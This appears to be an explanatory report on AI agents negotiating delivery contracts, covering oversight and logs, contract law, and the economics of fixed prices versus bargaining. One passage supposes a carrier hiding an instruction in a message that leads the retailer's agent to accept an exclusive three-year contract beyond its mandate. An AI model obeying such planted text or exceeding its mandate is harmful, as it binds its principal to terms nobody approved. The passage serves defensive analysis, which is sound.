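Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions. That works only if the agent doesn't ask too often. With 20 deliveries a day, someone who is asked about one of them can read the messages before deciding, but someone who is asked about ten will probably start approving them by habit. The mandate should also state what happens if nobody answers. The agent should treat silence as a refusal of any new term, but for a routine delivery it can fall back on the standard order so that the shop still gets its goods.

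The log should be somewhere the agent can't edit it. The retailer can use it to find out why a bad deal happened, and may need it as evidence against the carrier.

### What the law does with the result

In April 2026, as Colliander recounts, Anthropic wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf did not yet exist. That is largely true of rules on how an agent should treat its client or counterpart, but the law on whether software can bind a company is much older. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms.

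The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

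Under the model law, a party also can't rely on an action by the other side's system if it knew, or should have known, that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected that action. Suppose the carrier hides an instruction in a message and the retailer's agent then agrees to an exclusive three-year contract. The carrier would struggle to claim it thought the retailer expected this. The retailer still has to prove what happened, which is easier with a complete log. The rule helps less if the agent merely bargained badly and agreed to $93.

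Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program's unexpected trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program then sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin, because its programmer had set an extreme default price for when market data ran out. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

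Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about. A program doesn't know anything, so the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended, from the writing of the program up to the trades. The programmer hadn't foreseen that somebody's mistake would lead to trades at the extreme price, so the majority held Quoine to the contracts. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a serious error, and that the exchange was therefore entitled to reverse them.

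That reasoning suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers don't choose its individual offers and whose instructions may come from someone else. A court could consider what the developer, the employee who wrote the prompt or the person who received the alerts knew, and each may have known different things. Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a price range. If a fault makes the carrier's software quote $8,000 and the contract caps the price at $95, there is no accepted offer to dispute.

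A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about fares from the airline's website chatbot. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers liability for harm and doesn't determine which contracts are valid.

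The retailer should therefore tell its carriers in writing which parts of the mandate they can rely on. A carrier that knows the agent has no authority to agree to exclusivity will struggle to enforce an exclusivity clause that the agent accepted. A private limit protects the retailer much less. If the mandate stops at $85 but the carrier knows only the range of $55 to $95, the carrier can reasonably treat $92 as a valid price, so the retailer's program has to block that deal before anyone signs it.

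## When terms fixed in advance are more efficient than bargaining

Fixed terms can create more value than bargaining, even when the agents are competent and nobody is attacking them. When each side keeps its limit private, bargaining misses some deals that both sides would want. A well-chosen fixed price may miss only slightly more, and it takes almost no effort to use.

### Why some good deals fail

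Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that this loss is unavoidable. Their theorem is about one seller and one buyer of a single item. Each knows its own cost or value, but only the likely range of the other's. The two ranges overlap, so the item might or might not be worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. If both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can do all of these things:

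- let both sides refuse to take part;
- run without outside money;
- complete every deal in which the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

This holds for alternating offers, sealed bids and free-text chat, however good the agents are.

A procedure that completes every worthwhile deal needs both figures, so it must give each side a reason to report its own honestly. The simplest way is the one used in second-price auctions, where a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays. If a delivery is worth $100 to the retailer and costs the carrier $60, the retailer would pay the carrier's cost, $60, and the carrier would receive the retailer's value, $100. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (2017) points out that honesty is then the best policy for both, but that somebody has to supply the $40 difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem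 implies that no cleverer set of payments removes the need for a subsidy.

The theorem doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. If a delivery always costs between $50 and $70 and is always worth between $90 and $110, every deal goes through at a fixed price of $80, and bargaining over the price adds nothing. Many routine deliveries under a yearly contract are probably like this.

The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a company no matter how much money it already has. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their choices enough. A large retailer has little reason to be risk-averse about $80, so this exception matters more for deals that could bankrupt one side.

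### Why strategy-proof trade means a posted price

A company might want the stronger guarantee of a strategy-proof procedure, in which neither side can ever gain by lying. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that if such a procedure is voluntary and needs no outside money, it amounts to a posted price. The price doesn't depend on what either side says, and each can only accept or refuse it.

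*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) contains a short proof for procedures that don't use chance. Suppose a strategy-proof procedure completes a deal when the seller's cost is $40 and the buyer's value is $50, and another when the cost is $80 and the value is $90. It must then also complete a deal when the cost is $40 and the value is $90, because a higher value or a lower cost can't prevent a deal.

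In that third deal, the retailer can pay at most $50, because otherwise it would claim a value of $50 and pay less. The carrier must receive at least $80, because otherwise it would claim a cost of $80 and receive more. The procedure therefore pays out at least $30 more than it takes in. To avoid this shortfall, it must give up one of the first two deals. The same argument rules out any set of deals that couldn't all happen at one price.

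If a platform guarantees that nobody can gain by bluffing in unsubsidised bargaining over a price, it can do no better than a well-chosen posted price. This result covers only one unit of one good, so it doesn't show that a fixed price is the best procedure of this kind when the delivery window or the quantity is also open.

### How much bargaining can add

Suppose the retailer and the carrier consider a series of unusual deliveries. For each one, the retailer's value and the carrier's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each company knows only its own figure. Economists often use this case with a range of 0 to 1.

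Half of the possible deliveries are worth more than they cost, by $33.33 on average, so completing all of these would yield an average of $16.67 per possible delivery. At a fixed price of $50, each side accepts half the time, so a quarter of the possible deliveries go ahead. Those are worth $75 and cost $25 on average, a gain of $50 each, so the average yield per possible delivery is $12.50.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's example of the best possible bargaining is a game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson. In one version, the carrier and the retailer each write down a price at the same time. If the retailer's price is at least as high as the carrier's, they trade at the midpoint. In the most efficient equilibrium, the carrier asks for $25 plus two thirds of its cost, and the retailer bids $8.33 plus two thirds of what the delivery is worth to it. They therefore trade only if the delivery is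 worth at least $25 more to the retailer than it costs the carrier.

| Procedure | Yield on the 0-to-1 scale | Yield per possible delivery | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | 1/6 | $16.67 | 100% |
| Best possible bargaining | 9/64 | $14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | 1/8 | $12.50 | 75% |

The average gain from a completed delivery is $50 with both the best bargaining and the fixed price. Bargaining does better only because it completes about 28 of every 100 possible deliveries, compared with 25 at the fixed price. The two methods also complete different deliveries. If a delivery costs the carrier $60 and is worth $90, the two sides reach a deal by bargaining, but the carrier refuses the fixed price of $50. If it costs $40 and is worth $60, both sides accept the fixed price, but when they bargain, they exaggerate and fail to agree.

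Bargaining yields $1.56 more than the fixed price, or a ninth of bargaining's total yield. The fixed price is better if delay, errors and running costs together use up more than that ninth. The delay losses that Liang and Xu measured would exceed it, but they come from a different game with deliberately harsh assumptions about waiting.

Self-interested bargainers also can't do better than 84%. To reach it, both sides must know the ranges and exaggerate by the right amount, and the game also has equilibria that yield less. Agents that are more honest than is best for their principals could exceed 84%, but a principal would then gain by making its own agent less honest. The fixed price yields 75% as long as each agent can tell whether its principal would gain from trading at $50.

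### What happens when costs rise

Now suppose the carrier's costs rise by $40, so that a delivery costs anything from $40 to $140. Its worth to the retailer still ranges from $0 to $100. Far fewer deliveries are worthwhile, and the possible gain falls to $3.60:

| Procedure | Yield on the 0-to-1 scale | Yield per possible delivery | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | 0.036 | $3.60 | 100% |
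| Best possible bargaining | 0.0304 | $3.04 | 84% |
| Price raised to $70 | 0.027 | $2.70 | 75% |
| Old price of $50 | 0.015 | $1.50 | 42% |
| Price raised to $90 | 0.015 | $1.50 | 42% |

Bargaining now yields twice as much as the old price. Raising the price to $70 recovers most of the difference, leaving a gap that is again only a ninth of what bargaining yields. The old price did badly mainly because it was out of date, not because it was fixed.

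A clause that passes the carrier's whole $40 cost increase on to the retailer raises the price from $50 to $90. This does no better than leaving the price at $50, because the retailer refuses most deliveries at $90. The best price rises by only half as much as the carrier's costs, since the retailer's values haven't changed. Indexing the price to market prices may therefore work better than indexing it to costs, because market prices also reflect what buyers will pay.

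Small changes in cost do little harm. If costs rise by $10, the old price still captures 74% of the possible gain. The share falls to 70% at $20 and 61% at $30, and at $50 no deals happen. The companies need a rule for when to reopen the price, but they don't need to update it every day.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain as long as the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. After the $40 rise, the median cost is $90 and the median value is $50, so this guarantee no longer applies.

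### Stale prices in freight

*The end of "set it and forget it" pricing?* (Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi, 2022) describes American trucking contracts that fix a price, often for a year, but bind neither side to a volume. The customer may offer fewer loads than it forecast, and the carrier may refuse any load. In a period of weak demand, contracted carriers accepted 81.9% of the loads they were offered. When demand picked up from July 2017, acceptance fell to 68.5%.

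After a refusal, the customer tries backup carriers and then the spot market, where companies buy single trips at the day's price. When that market is tight, the spot price is typically about 35% above the contract price. The customer therefore tends to lose its contract price when that price would save it the most.

The same thing is happening in 2026. Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that in July the average US contract rate was $2.94 a mile and the average spot rate was $3.05. Contract rates had risen 22% in a year and spot rates 49%, so a year earlier the spot rate had been about 36 cents below the contract rate. By September, carriers across the country were refusing more contracted loads, according to FreightWaves' *Freight Market Alert* (2026).

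Acocella and colleagues suggest linking some contract prices to a market index. Their analysis indicates that this would help most with brokers, which hire other companies' trucks, and with loads far above the usual volume. Brokers were about five times as responsive to the spot price as carriers that owned their trucks. Those carriers were less willing to take the extra loads. With a spot price of $1,000 in a tight market, a customer would have to pay them $940 to get 90% of its extra loads accepted, 13% more than for its usual volume. A retailer could therefore index the price of extra loads and leave the ordinary price fixed.

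Harris and Nguyen (2023), in *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market*, used records of American truck deliveries to estimate that moving every load to the spot market would cause a loss equal to about 25% of a typical trip's operating cost. Carriers and customers that know each other would lose benefits that the price doesn't show, possibly including faster loading and smoother payment.

Contracts with ideal indexed prices would increase the benefits that long-term partners get from each other by 11% to 28%. But they would also leave fewer trucks available on the spot market, and the two effects roughly cancel out except when demand is high. A retailer that indexes its prices may therefore gain partly at other companies' expense. Bargaining over each load with a regular partner could also preserve the benefits of the relationship, but these simulations don't test agents that do this.

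A stricter contract could forbid refusals, but the retailer would probably have to pay more for it. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (Faltings, 2025) finds that carriers bid less for contracts they can leave cheaply, so customers have a reason to keep cancellation penalties low. *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry* (Harris and Nguyen, 2025) finds that customers deter refusals mainly by threatening to end the relationship. Agents can set cancellation penalties and threaten to end relationships without bargaining over the price of each load.

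### Investments made for one customer

Some terms need to be fixed early because one side has to spend money before the work starts. Suppose the carrier can pay $12,000 for racks that fit only this retailer's crates. The racks would cut its cost per delivery from $60 to $40, saving $20,000 over 1,000 deliveries, so the investment would leave the two companies $8,000 better off together.

If the agents bargain over each delivery and split the surplus evenly, the price is $80 before the carrier buys the racks and $70 afterwards. The carrier then keeps only half the saving, $10,000, and loses $2,000 on the investment. If it foresees this, it won't buy the racks. A contract for 1,000 deliveries at $80 lets the carrier keep the whole saving, so buying the racks is worthwhile.

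Once the carrier has paid for racks that are useless elsewhere, the retailer can demand a lower price, which is the usual form of the hold-up problem. The better the retailer's agent is at noticing and exploiting this, the more cautious the carrier should be about investing. A fixed price alone doesn't solve the problem, because under contracts like those Acocella and colleagues describe, the retailer could threaten to stop sending loads. The carrier also needs a guaranteed volume, or compensation if the retailer leaves early.

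The danger is smaller where both sides can easily find other partners. Hubbard (2001), in *Contractual form and market thickness in trucking*, found that doubling the amount of business in a local market made simple spot deals about 30% more likely for long trips. The evidence for short trips was weaker. A carrier should agree the price before buying special equipment for a single remote factory, but can safely leave it open when running an ordinary van in a busy city.

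### When companies negotiate instead of using an auction

Companies also negotiate when they could ask for competing bids. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) studied private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. It suggests that auctions may work poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few builders are available to bid.

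Bids are easy to compare only if everyone is bidding for the same thing. If the plans for a cold store omit the drainage, one builder may include it in the price and another may win by leaving it out. A builder that spots the omission during an auction has little reason to mention it, because it can charge for the extra work after winning. In a negotiation, the owner and the builder can correct the plans before agreeing on a price.

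Public authorities usually have to hold auctions, but private buyers can choose to negotiate instead. In *Auction Versus Negotiation in Public Procurement*, Chong, Staropoli and Yvrande-Billon note that competitive tendering is far from private buyers' preferred method, but they still call the relative efficiency of auctions and negotiation a puzzle. The results are difficult to compare directly because buyers tend to negotiate the harder projects, which might have gone wrong under any method.

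This is good evidence against using a fixed menu or an auction for work that nobody can fully describe. It is much weaker evidence for bargaining at runtime, because people can negotiate a building contract before the work starts. The retailer could similarly negotiate how a carrier will serve a new chilled warehouse, perhaps with an agent's help, and then use the agreed terms for every delivery.

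### The argument that agents make bargaining cheap

The best economic argument for bargaining at runtime is that most current contracts reflect the cost of human labour. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market help determine how companies are organised. These transaction costs include the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do all of this work at very low cost.

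In their view, computing power limits an agent's bargaining more than time does. An agent can start months early, negotiate with many counterparts at once and keep going long after a person would have settled. It therefore becomes worthwhile to tailor deals too small to justify an employee's attention. Agents could also work out what their principals want in enough detail to make more complex market procedures practical, including ones that require each participant to rank thousands of options.

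The standard case seems to support this. If a negotiation costs a few cents, bargaining keeps nearly all of its $1.56 lead. That figure also excludes the gains from changing other terms. On an ordinary day, widening the two-hour window to the whole day adds $15 to the surplus, almost ten times as much. And if an agent can approach 40 carriers instead of four, stronger competition limits how much each can exaggerate its costs, so fewer good deals fail.

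However, agents also make fixed terms easier to keep up to date. The carrier's software could recalculate its menu every morning from its van routes, and the retailer's agent could check 40 such menus in seconds. The retailer would get much of the benefit of fresh information and competition without bargaining. If agents make both methods easier, bargaining should be judged against an updated menu rather than last year's price.

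Making bargaining easier also doesn't remove private information, which can prevent the efficient result that Coase (1960) argued parties would reach without transaction costs. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) studied a case in which each side privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a change. Under their assumptions, which include uniformly distributed gains and losses, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. A retailer and a carrier in this position would move away from their standard delivery window less often than they should, however easily their agents could negotiate.

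Bargaining may also not stay cheap. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent does better with more computing power, the price of using one could rise with the stakes. In a negotiation over price alone, the retailer might spend another dollar on computing to win two dollars from the carrier, and the carrier might do the same. If the two companies together spend more than $1.56 extra per possible delivery, they would be better off with the fixed price.

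Shahidi and colleagues also warn about congestion. When applying for a job costs nothing, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. A carrier could receive thousands of requests for quotes from agents that never intend to book. The carrier could charge a few cents per request, as some websites have begun to charge AI programs that read their pages. Sellers may also make their prices harder for agents to compare.

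Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open. Their argument is strongest for multi-term deals that companies currently leave on standard terms because they lack the staff to negotiate them. It is weakest for frequent, simple purchases at a price that software can easily update.

### Auctions with equal budgets

A third possibility is to fix the procedure in advance and let the agents' bids set the price. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions for sharing scarce resources among agents, such as computing power or access to data. Each user's agent would start with the same amount of a special currency, so users couldn't outbid others just by being richer.

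The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Suppose carriers A and B each get 100 points to bid for the retailer's early and late loading slots. The early slot is worth 70 points to A and 60 to B, and the late slot is worth 30 to A and 40 to B. If the early slot costs 30 points and the late one is free, A gains 40 from the early slot and would gain 30 from the late one, while B gains 40 from the late slot and would gain 30 from the early one, so neither wants to swap.

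Equal starting positions can also reduce the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two partners who each own half of an asset can, under standard assumptions, divide it efficiently. Neither partner knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so exaggerating the asset's value is risky. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, by contrast, the seller always wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

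Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally capable. A better agent may bid more effectively or get more out of the resources it wins, and the auction ignores people who have no agent. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed the scheme but not tested it. It is better suited to sharing one owner's resource, such as a loading dock, among several users than to an ordinary purchase, in which the retailer spends its own money.

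The paper also predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain ever faster to get better deals, much as trading programs do on stock markets. It cites as a warning the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden fall in share prices. Agents would gain much less from speed if bids had a fixed deadline, as in the contract net.

### Measurements that would settle the question

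A retailer can test the two views on its own deliveries by randomly assigning routes to last year's price, a menu that the carrier updates every day, or bounded bargaining. The menu group matters most because, without it, the retailer might credit bargaining with gains that came from using up-to-date prices.

A test comparing a fixed-price menu with bargaining should assign each whole route to one or the other, because a carrier that expects to bargain tomorrow may refuse today's fixed price. The menu and the bargaining agents should also offer the same delivery windows. Otherwise, the test can't separate the benefit of bargaining from the benefit of having more choices.

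For each route, the retailer should record:

- how often the companies fail to make a worthwhile delivery, and why;
- the gain from each completed delivery, including any change of window;
- the full cost of reaching the deal, including computing, staff time, delay, errors and disputes;
- how far market prices have moved since the last update;
- whether carriers keep investing in equipment for that retailer.

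If the retailer measures only what it pays, it could mistake a saving made at the carrier's expense for greater efficiency. An independent auditor could collect both companies' figures and report only the totals.

With the figures in the standard case, the test would need about 3,700 possible deliveries in each of two groups to detect a $1.56 difference between them, even if the deliveries don't affect one another. A retailer considering 20 deliveries a day would need about a year to compare just the updated menu with bargaining. Larger gains from better delivery windows would take less time to detect.

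If bargaining beats the updated menu by more than the full cost of bargaining, that would support Shahidi and colleagues' argument for that kind of delivery. If its advantage disappears once the menu is up to date, the retailer should keep the menu. But one company's test can't measure congestion, because congestion depends on how many other companies' agents are asking the same carriers for quotes. Carriers or trading platforms would have to track how many requests they receive for each booking, and what it costs to answer them, as more companies start using agents.
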